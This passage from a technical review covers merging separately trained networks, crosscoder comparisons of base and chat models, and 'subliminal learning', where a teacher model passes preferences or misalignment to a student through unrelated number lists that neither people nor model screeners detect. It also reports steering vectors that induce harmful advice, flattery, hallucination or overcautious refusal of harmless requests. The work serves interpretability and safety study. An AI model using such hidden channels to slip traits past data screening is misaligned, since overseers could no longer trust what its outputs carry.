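Ainsworth and colleagues also used the method to merge larger groups of as many as 32 networks. Merging five MNIST networks lowered the test loss from an average of 0.129 to 0.073, although accuracy fell slightly, from about 98.6% to 98.3%. Aligning a group pair by pair can produce inconsistent reorderings, because mapping units from network A to B, then to C and back to A may not return every unit to its starting position. In 2024, Crisostomi and colleagues proposed a method that forces the reorderings to agree around such cycles.

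The conjecture is hard to refute, since failing to find a good reordering doesn't mean that none exists. But it cannot hold for all networks that perform well. Ainsworth and colleagues construct two tiny networks that label a point positive when its first coordinate is negative and its second is positive. One network tests the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its next layer, and the other does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly. Each has two hidden layers of two units, so there are only four reorderings to check. None removes the barrier, because the two networks perform the same computations in different layers. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that ordinary training must favour solutions that can be aligned, but they do not explain why. They also report failures for networks early in training, for some learning rates, and for VGG networks on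 MNIST, an easy task.

### Variance collapse

Even well-matched units do not respond identically, and averaging them shrinks their signal. If two units have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

½(1 + ρ)σ²

If two matched units have a correlation of 0.6, averaging them removes a fifth of their variance. If the same loss occurred at each of ten layers, about 11% of the variance would remain. Jordan and colleagues named this problem "variance collapse" in 2022. It is especially damaging in networks that use batch normalisation. These networks rescale each unit with a mean and variance stored during training, but the averaged network's units no longer have those statistics.

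Jordan and colleagues' correction, REPAIR, measures the mean and spread of each unit in the two original networks, then rescales the merged unit so that its mean and spread match the averages of the two originals. This requires some data but no further training. Ainsworth and colleagues likewise recalculated the stored statistics for their ResNet-50. Their CIFAR networks did not have this problem because they used layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each input.

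### Why transformers are harder

Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, allow many more changes that leave the network's function intact. One can reorder the feed-forward units, make the compensating changes to queries, keys and values described earlier, and reorder the attention heads, which work separately within a layer before their results are added together.

The hidden states between layers are harder to align. Every layer reads from a shared vector called the residual stream and adds its output to it, so the same transformation has to work for every layer. Many current models normalise this vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotating a vector doesn't change its size, so once the gains have been moved into the neighbouring weights, one can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust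 the weights to compensate. Such a rotation can mix the coordinates together, and reordering them cannot undo that.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay where they are, the only remaining possibilities are reorderings and sign flips. Sign flips are enough to make ordinary matching fail, because a coordinate's true partner may respond with the opposite sign and so get the lowest score instead of the highest. Sweeney scrambled models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a known reordering and random sign flips. Matching by raw score recovered just under half of the positions, while matching by absolute score recovered all of them.

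Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, combine these symmetries. They find one rotation for the residual stream and a reordering for every feed-forward part, and they pair attention heads by comparing the products of matrices that determine what each head does. In a further step, learned matching, they adjust all of these to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. They tested the method on small vision transformers and on two language models built like GPT-2, which they trained from scratch on books. The barriers were:

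| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, no rotation | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier for the language models is measured in log loss. A value of 0.41 means that perplexity at the worst point on the line is about 1.5 times the perplexity expected from the two endpoints, compared with about 77 times without alignment. Nearly all of learned matching's improvement over weight matching came from a better rotation, and it hardly changed the reorderings. It also needed training text, a quarter of a pass compared with the five passes used to train each model.

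### Language models from separate pretraining runs

The language models of Theus and colleagues have 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, which implies about 45 million parameters if they reuse their input word vectors at the output, as GPT-2 does. This may be the largest pair of separately pretrained generative language models merged in equal proportion for which a barrier has been published. Sweeney reports a similar result for a pair with 10 million parameters. The barrier fell from 1.68 without alignment to 0.66 with reordering, and to 0.42 with both reordering and sign flips. Verma and Elbayad had aligned BERT models with different random starting weights in 2024. BERT's base version has about 110 million parameters, but it fills in missing words instead of continuing text. Theus and colleagues note that the alignment lowered the barrier without removing it.

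Two results for larger models come from networks that share a pretrained base. Sweeney reduces a barrier of 6.14 to zero for Llama-2-7B, but one of the two networks is a copy of the pretrained model that Sweeney scrambled and then fine-tuned for 50 steps. This shows that the method can undo a scramble at that size, but not that a good alignment exists between two separately trained 7-billion-parameter models. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) aligns the attention parts of seven RoBERTa models, also fine-tuned from one base, and beats its strongest baseline by 7.7 points on average.

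In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) merge much larger models without any alignment. They pad the weights of Qwen2.5-14B with zeros to fit the shape of Qwen2.5-32B, then mix the two at ratios of 2:98 or 4:96. The two models, which probably had separate pretraining runs, average 70.4% and 74.2% on sixteen benchmarks, and the best mixture reaches 75.3%. Mixtures closer to half and half often collapse. The result is weak evidence about whether the two models share a basin, because a network that is at least 96% one model remains very close to that model. The gain of about one point may also be overstated, because it is the best result from several ratios.

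### Two ways to merge, only one of which makes states readable

Weight matching works by making the two networks' hidden states more alike, so that each layer of one network receives roughly its usual input. But networks C and D could be averaged even though they couldn't read each other's states, and Ito, Yamada and colleagues found something similar in trained networks.

For VGG-11 at 16 times the standard width, averaging networks without reordering their units reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 points, while averaging after weight matching reduced it by 7.0 points. Randomly reordering the units first did little harm, so the success can't depend on corresponding units being in the same positions.

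Their explanation goes back to the cross-readings, the terms in which one network's weights act on the other's hidden state. In these wide networks the cross-readings are close to zero:

W_A H_B ≈ 0 and W_B H_A ≈ 0

Under reciprocal orthogonality, each network uses only a few of the many directions available in a wide layer, and the other network's weights respond only weakly to those directions. The averaged network can then run both computations side by side, and it behaves like an ensemble.

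Two networks can be mergeable even when one cannot read the other's hidden states. Suppose network E has four hidden units, with incoming and outgoing weights both equal to (1, −1, 0, 0), and network F has (0, 0, 1, −1) for both. Each computes x. Their average has (½, −½, ½, −½) for both and computes x/2, which has the right sign and is easy to rescale. But E's outgoing weights turn every hidden state of F into zero, so E can read nothing from F. Moving F's last two units to the front makes F identical to E. The average then computes exactly x, and E reads F's states perfectly.

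The halving in this example also occurs at every layer of real networks. At layer ℓ, the merged state is 2^(1−ℓ) times the mean of the two originals, so at layer ten it is 1/512 of that mean. This leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes its probability far too low. Ito, Yamada and colleagues therefore rescale the outputs before measuring the loss.

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, turn this into a method. They search for the reordering that makes the cross-readings as small as possible, nearly the reverse of what weight matching does. The percentages of test images that equal-weight averages classified correctly were:

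| Network and images | Originals | No reordering | Weight matching | Smallest cross-readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512-unit layers, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| VGG-11, standard width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11, twice as wide, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 64.6 |

The method can also merge networks trained on different classes. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai did this with two ResNet-20s, each trained on a different half of the CIFAR-10 classes, by adding the reordered weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinkage. The merged network classified 83.3% of images correctly, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble. Weight matching did worse than no reordering. All these networks are image classifiers, and nobody seems to have tried the method on language models.

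A low barrier after reordering can therefore occur whether the other network reads the states well or ignores them completely. Distinguishing these cases requires applying the reordering to the hidden states themselves and checking the result on new inputs. Sweeney did this for pairs of language models. Descendants of the same base largely kept their coordinates. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, which had undergone continued pretraining, 96.2% of coordinates matched the one in the same position. The match is close enough to reveal ancestry. All coordinates of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched those of its actual parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but only 0.2% matched those of the earlier Qwen2-1.5B.

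Merging models within a lineage relies on these inherited positions. Sweeney averaged two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the merged model reached 91.2% accuracy on a news classification task. When Sweeney reordered one fine-tune and flipped signs in it, without changing its function, the merged model's accuracy fell to 27.0%. Matching the two fine-tunes by absolute score restored it to 91.3%.

No such repair worked between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Sweeney treats as separate pretraining runs. Sweeney fitted maps from one model's hidden states to the other's and scored them on new text by R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. The best reordering of coordinates scored −0.74, and allowing sign flips raised this only to −0.72. Only about 1% of coordinates kept the same partner across different kinds of text. A general linear map, which can blend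 coordinates freely, reached 0.47, so the two models' states are related in a way that no reordering of coordinates can capture.

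## Comparing the features of a base model and its chat version

Sweeney's comparison followed single coordinates of the hidden state, but a feature is usually a direction, meaning a pattern across many coordinates. Since only a few features matter for any given token, a model can also hold far more features than its hidden state has coordinates, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. Researchers call this superposition. Inspecting coordinates one by one therefore doesn't reveal which features a descendant has kept.

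Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find the features. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the state by multiplying each nonzero number by its own fixed vector and adding the results. The hidden state for a token in a French contract might be rebuilt as 3 times a "French" vector plus 1.5 times a "legal" vector. The vectors form a dictionary, and researchers label each entry by looking at the text on which it is most active. But if they train a separate dictionary for each of two models, they don't know which entries in one match which entries in the other.

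### One code and two decoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to compare two models with a single dictionary. For each token, it takes the hidden states of both models and produces one shared code. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the activity of feature j as

f_j = ReLU(e_j^base · h^base + e_j^chat · h^chat + b_j)

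where h^base and h^chat are the two hidden states and the other symbols are learned numbers. Each model then has its own decoder vector for the feature, and the crosscoder rebuilds the two states separately:

h^base ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^base + c^base

h^chat ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^chat + c^chat

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's states, its base decoder vector should shrink towards zero. The relative norm difference expresses this as a number between 0 and 1:

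Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)]

Minder and colleagues label a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Suppose a feature has a chat vector of length 2.0 and a base vector of length 0.3. Then Δ = ½ (1 + 1.7/2.0) = 0.925, so the feature is chat-only. If the base vector had length 1.8, Δ would be 0.55 and the feature would be shared. If it had length 1.0, Δ would be 0.75 and the feature would have no label. A feature is shared if the shorter vector is at least 80% as long as the longer one, and base-only or chat-only if it is at most 20% as long.

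### Chat-only features that the base model also has

Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with its chat version. They recorded hidden states at the middle layer while both models processed web pages and chat conversations, and trained two crosscoders with 73,728 features each. In both, about 100 features are active on a typical token. The crosscoders differ in how they keep the code sparse. The older method, L1, adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

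μ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The newer method, BatchTopK, has no such penalty. It ranks all feature activities in a batch of n inputs, weighted by the lengths of the decoder vectors, keeps the top n × k and sets the rest to zero. The two methods gave very different counts:

| Class | Δ | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
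| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

The remaining features lie between the cut-offs or are hardly ever active. Shared features make up about 73% of the first dictionary and 85% of the second, but the number of chat-only features differs by a factor of more than 20.

Most of the extra chat-only features are errors, and Minder and colleagues trace them to two faults in the L1 penalty. The first, complete shrinkage, affects features that are present in both models but weaker in the base. Suppose a feature has strength 2 in the chat model's states and 0.4 in the base model's, and that, in a simplified crosscoder, each vector length d is chosen to minimise ½(strength − d)² + 0.5d. The best length is the strength minus 0.5, or zero if that would be negative. The chat vector gets length 1.5 and the base vector gets length 0, so the feature looks exclusive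 to the chat model even though it is present in the base model at a fifth of the strength.

The second fault, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones. A shared feature with activity 3 and two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together have a combined penalty of 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6 and rebuild the same states. BatchTopK limits how many features can be active, so it favors the shared feature, which takes up one place instead of two.

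In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one base-only and one chat-only, whose vectors pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. The base and chat models apparently encoded those concepts similarly but used them in different situations.

To check the labels, they took each supposedly exclusive feature's chat vector and fitted the multiplier with which it best accounted for the base model's states. They did the same for the chat model's states and divided the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. They repeated the comparison on other models and their descendants. In this table, a label counts as false if the ratio is above 0.6:

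| Tuned model | Tuned-only, L1 | False | Tuned-only, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further tuned on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, further tuned on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

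On this evidence, fine-tuning adds few features and leaves most of the dictionary usable for both models. But BatchTopK also has a bias, which favours shared features. It selects a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared feature's total gain is 1.2. Minder and colleagues tried letting each model choose its active features independently. This produced more chat-only features, but the number that passed their checks did not increase. The strict cut-off at 0.9 also misses some real differences. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features that leaned most towards the chat model, 301 had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder.

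Most of the BatchTopK chat-only features have recognisable roles in conversation. Some are active when a user asks for harmful instructions, others when a user states something false or asks about the model's emotions. About 40% are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Features for these markers would have been of little use to the base model.

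### Shared features can point in different directions

A feature counts as shared when its two decoder vectors have similar lengths, whatever their directions. Networks A and B, which compute the same function with their two hidden units swapped, show why this matters. At x = 2, A's hidden state is (2, 0) and B's is (0, 2). A crosscoder could describe both with one feature for positive inputs, using the vector (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Both vectors have length 1, so Δ is exactly 0.5 and the feature is shared. But the two vectors are at right angles, and B still gets the sign wrong when it receives A's state. **A shared feature in a crosscoder therefore does not establish that one model can use the other's hidden states.**

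The cosine between the paired vectors is more informative. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the Gemma comparison, 90% of shared features in the L1 crosscoder had a cosine above 0.9, but only 61% did in the BatchTopK crosscoder. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Reading such a feature along the chat model's direction recovers 90% of the base model's signal. The rest of the vector, a component 44% as long as the original, is at right angles to that direction and could register as other features in the chat model.

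These figures suggest that most directions approximately survive chat-tuning, but the measurement is imperfect. Minder and colleagues started each feature's two decoder vectors from identical values, so some of the agreement may be left over from that initialization. The crosscoder also computes each feature's activity from both models' states together, so the activity might differ between the models if it were computed from each one separately.

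A more direct test is to run the chat model on the base model's states, which Minder and colleagues did to find out which features cause chat behaviour. They replaced the chat model's state at the middle layer with the base model's state for the same text and ran the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the chat model's usual ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The texts were 512 conversations with replies already written by the chat model.

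The substitution changed the predictions, especially near the start of a reply, where the divergence was more than three times as high as over the whole reply. (They left out each reply's very first token and measured the next nine.) They then modified the base state in several ways to see how much of the divergence disappeared:

| Change to the base model's state | Reduction, first nine tokens measured | Reduction, whole reply |
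|---|---|---|
| Swap its reconstruction for the chat model's | 78% | 59% |
| Add the half of 3,176 BatchTopK features that lean most towards chat | 50% | not given here |
| Add the other half | 6% | not given here |

Replacing the base model's states with the chat model's on the template tokens alone did about as well as adding the more chat-like half of the features. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from a few markers that the base model had little chance to learn, rather than from the words of the conversation. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed, so counts of shared features leave out a lot. The combined model only predicted tokens in existing replies, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would write its own.

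### Steering a tuned model and its parent with one vector

Chat-tuning is broad, whereas many developers fine-tune on a single narrow subject. The resulting changes can be small and rare, so they contribute little to the reconstruction error, and an ordinary crosscoder spends its active places on common shared features instead. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' states as well as the states themselves. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add the term

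‖(h^tuned − h^parent) − Σ_j f_j (d_j^tuned − d_j^parent)‖²

where the sum runs only over the other 80%, so that shared features cannot absorb the difference. They also generate replies to 100,000 prompts with the parent and to another 100,000 with the tuned model, then run both models on all of this text. The replies contain traces of the fine-tuning even when the prompts have nothing to do with it.

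Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, and one hinted at a secret word without saying it. In all ten, the method found at least one feature that affected the trained behaviour. Earlier crosscoder designs did so for at most six. As a control, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences.

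Kassem and colleagues also applied the directions they found to both models, which bears on direct reuse. They steered the models by adding a multiple of a vector to the hidden states during a run. One tuned model had learned false claims about baking. Its parent normally disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when steered with the feature's vector. For the models tuned on harmful advice, one direction produced such advice in the parent too, and another made both parent and tuned model refuse even harmless requests. The results were weaker for a model trained to prefer cats, whose parent talked more about animals in general when steered.

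A vector can evidently have much the same effect in a parent model and its descendant without any translation. But most of the parents were already chat models, so this is evidence about two closely related models and only weak evidence about the difference between a raw base model and its chat version. The crosscoder also learned the vectors from both models' states. Finally, steering is a fairly lenient test because it only requires one strong push to have the intended effect, whereas a latent message has to convey many features at once and in the right amounts.

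A 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, as described by Kassem and colleagues, relies on the same stability. It computes sparse autoencoder features for a parent model and its fine-tuned version, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and searches about 1,000 of the features that changed most. The subtraction is meaningful only if a feature keeps roughly the same direction in both models. Minder and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one by Kissane and colleagues on refusals by base models, as evidence that directions that causally affect behaviour persist through fine-tuning.

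### Crosscoders for models from different developers

Until recently, published work used crosscoders to compare models within a lineage. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied them to two pairs of models without a common base: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models in each pair split text into different tokens, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first had to match up their states. Where one model has the token "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", the procedure extends the shorter stretch until both cover the same text, then pairs the states of the last tokens. It succeeded on about 99% of sample texts.

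Jiralerspong and Bricken's main method, the dedicated-feature crosscoder, divides the dictionary before training. Of its 131,072 features, 5% are available only to the first model, 5% only to the second and 90% to both. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's states from that model's own 5% and the shared 90%. An exclusive feature therefore has a decoder vector of exactly zero in the other model, and training does not push it to become shared. The 90% is a setting, not a measure of how many of the two models' features matched.

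Their ordinary crosscoder, which has no such division, gives a better idea of how many features would count as shared, though they don't report a share. Among the 500 features that lean most towards Qwen, the median feature's Llama vector is about 21% as long as its Qwen vector. By the 20% cut-off used for Gemma, at most 250 of the 131,072 features, or 0.2%, would be exclusive to Qwen, about the same proportion as the chat-only features in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder. At least 250 would be exclusive to Llama, and possibly many more. The comparison is rough because the dictionaries differ in size and training, but it suggests that a low count of exclusive features is poor evidence of common ancestry. In the second pair, the hidden states have different lengths, 4,096 and 2,880 numbers, so neither model could take the other's raw state as input, but the crosscoder can still give them shared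 features.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the division on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the ordinary one, but it usually also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. In the real models, the dedicated-feature crosscoder found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and a GPT-OSS feature for refusing requests on copyright grounds. Steering with each feature changed the model's answers accordingly. A similar Communist Party feature appeared in the DeepSeek model, but that model is derived from a Qwen3 base model, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

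Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Both Llama and Qwen had supposedly exclusive features for hacking instructions, violence and sexual content, and one of Llama's was for descriptions of hiking trails. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that calling a feature exclusive is a claim about how a model represents a concept, and does not imply that the other model lacks the concept.

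They also used the shared features to carry steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They started with vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, which they had found in Llama without the crosscoder. For each one, they picked the ten shared features whose Llama vectors were most similar to it, and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors:

v^Qwen = Σ_i w_i d_i^Qwen / Σ_i w_i

Here w_i is the cosine between the original vector and feature i's Llama vector. They then rescaled the result to the original vector's length. The highest cosine for any single feature was 0.38, so no feature captured a whole behaviour. In the published examples, the translated vectors still made Qwen flatter users, invent facts or write menacing replies much as Llama did. The evidence is mainly sample replies, and the translation depended on a dictionary trained on 100 million pairs of matched tokens. Kassem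 and colleagues also needed a crosscoder to find their vectors, but they could then add the same vector to both a tuned model and its parent.

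## Subliminal learning between models with the same starting weights

A steering vector can affect a tuned model and the model it was tuned from in much the same way, but someone has to insert it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model can also pass a preference to a closely related model through text that has nothing to do with the preference. The effect seemed to require a common base model, so it became well-known evidence that such models share something unrelated models lack.

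### Owls in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues start with two copies of one model. They give one copy, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) saying that it loves owls. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers and keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune the other copy, the student, on those replies without giving it the owl prompt. After fine-tuning, the student names owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. As a control, they train another student on numbers from a copy that was not given the owl prompt.

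The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. A student became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's reasoning, even though Cloud and colleagues had kept only correct solutions with no visible sign of misalignment. Neither people inspecting the data nor language models prompted to look for the traits reliably found them.

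Li, Ying and colleagues (2026, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*) replicated the effect with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student of the cat-loving teacher named cats as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for the control student. Other replications found smaller effects. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*) found that the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to at most 50.4% under Qwen's default system prompt, but the same student's share fell to 12.9% with an empty system prompt. They saw no effect for dolphins, and none in Llama 3.1.

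Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that limits the change in each weight matrix to the product of two narrow matrices. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights without that limit. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA width and varied the amount of data. With 25,800 lists, the narrowest LoRA student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student only 3%. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. LoRA therefore isn't necessary, and a failed transfer may only mean the student had too little data or the wrong settings.

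### Pairs of teachers and students

Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers with a different base model:

| Teacher and student | Same base model? | Did the preference transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 nano | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5 | Yes | Yes, for a few animals |
| GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 | No | No |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | Probably | Yes |
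| Other pairs of different GPT models | Apparently not | Not reliably |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o transmit preferences to each other even though they have different names. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint. If so, shared starting weights matter more than the name, and models that two companies fine-tuned from the same downloaded base model would also share starting weights. But the shared checkpoint is an inference, so this pair is weaker evidence than a pair with a documented history.

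### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem for the case in which the trait is in the teacher's weights. Let θ₀ be the weights both models start from and τ the teacher's change, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + τ. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step to make its outputs more like the teacher's on some set of inputs. If the changes are small, the two models' outputs differ by about Jτ, where J again contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For a squared error, gradient descent multiplies this difference by Jᵀ and by the learning rate η, so the student's weights change by

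Δ ≈ η JᵀJτ

The inner product of the two models' changes is then

τ · Δ ≈ η ‖Jτ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so a small enough step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small step that lowered some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step doesn't raise that loss.

Suppose a model has two weights, gives w₁ + w₂ as its output on number prompts and gives w₁ as its output on questions about owls. With η = ½, one step on the number output has these results:

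| | w₁ | w₂ | Number output | Owl output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Student after one step from the shared start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unrelated student before training | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unrelated student after one step | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.2 | −0.15 |

Both students learn to match the teacher's number output. In the process, the related student acquires half of the owl preference, while the unrelated one acquires the opposite preference because most of its error came from its different starting weights rather than from the teacher's owl preference.

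In a real network, the derivatives also differ between the two starting points. If J_S and J_T are the derivatives for student and teacher, and d is the teacher's starting output minus the student's, the inner product becomes

τ · Δ ≈ η (J_Sτ) · (J_Tτ + d)

This expression can be positive or negative. The shared start makes d zero and the two sets of derivatives equal, which turns the expression into a square.

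The theorem covers a single small step, but real students take hundreds or thousands. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment above, in which the teacher differs from the student only in its prompt and τ is zero. Cloud and colleagues also got the same effect from fine-tuned teachers, which are closer to the theorem's assumptions.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It can then classify digits, although its training included no digit images or labels.

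Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times with three extra outputs. The students classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. In 78% of training steps, copying the extra outputs also pushed the student towards better digit classification. This push was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075 between the copying and classification gradients. When they removed it from every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student copied the extra outputs just as well. So the alignment the theorem guarantees for one step persists weakly over many steps and causes the transfer, at least in this network.

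In a similar test, Li and colleagues found that students with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2%, compared with 9.5% for students with different starting weights. They took this as confirmation that shared starting weights are necessary for subliminal learning.

In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) tested which of the starting weights have to match. They gave the student new random hidden layers but kept its original output layers. Digit classification transferred less efficiently, but it reappeared once there were enough extra outputs. It also transferred when the student had one more or one fewer hidden layer, or was a convolutional network. When the layer for the ten digit outputs had new random weights, the student stayed at chance however many extra outputs it copied. New random weights for the extra outputs strongly suppressed the effect.

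Their explanation is that the extra outputs are fixed projections of the teacher's last hidden state. A student that reproduces enough of these projections on enough inputs has to build a similar hidden state, which the digit layer it shares with the teacher can then read. This would also explain why transfer failed in Li and colleagues' test, if the different starting weights included different output layers. Sharing all the starting weights was not always enough. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the output layers drifted during training and transfer collapsed.

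This refutes the claim that all the starting weights must match, but the successful students still shared their output layers with the teacher. Two separately pretrained language models normally have different output layers and often use different tokens. Brockers and colleagues expect their explanation to apply to language models within a family, but leave open whether it applies across families with different tokenizers.

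### What the numbers carry

A student language model is usually trained only on the numbers its teacher picked, not on the teacher's full set of probabilities. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces the signal to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would pick different tokens. Masking these positions during training mostly removed the transfer. Fine-tuning a single early layer was enough to produce the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

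Divergence tokens locate the signal but don't explain how it produces a preference for owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the system prompt acts mainly like a steering vector, which the student learns to imitate. They calculated this vector as the average difference between the teacher's hidden states with and without the prompt. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, and adding it without any prompt produced transfer. During training, the student's hidden states shifted in a direction closely aligned with the vector, and adding that shift to the original model gave it the preference too.

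On this account, the vector has a meaningful effect on answers about animals, but its effect on numbers is accidental and depends on the details of one model's weights. A student with similar weights can fit the numbers by learning the vector, but an unrelated student can't, because its own vector for the same animal changes the numbers differently. Blank and colleagues checked this by steering a model with its own vector and measuring how well it predicted numbers written by another model. Steering made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, but it helped in every setting between two versions of OLMo 3.

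*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also reports that the signal depends on accidental structure in the weights, and that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student increased transfer 2.7 times in Gemma and 1.8 times in Llama. But it finds that students imitate a steering vector only when their teacher was steered rather than prompted. This conflicts with the result from Blank and colleagues, and it is unclear which holds more widely. *Beyond Owls* (2026) adds that students can acquire skills, such as counting letters, beyond the level the original model reached with any system prompt tested. This suggests that the channel can carry more than simple preferences, though a steering vector could still explain the result, since it might do more than any prompt.

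### Small models with different random seeds

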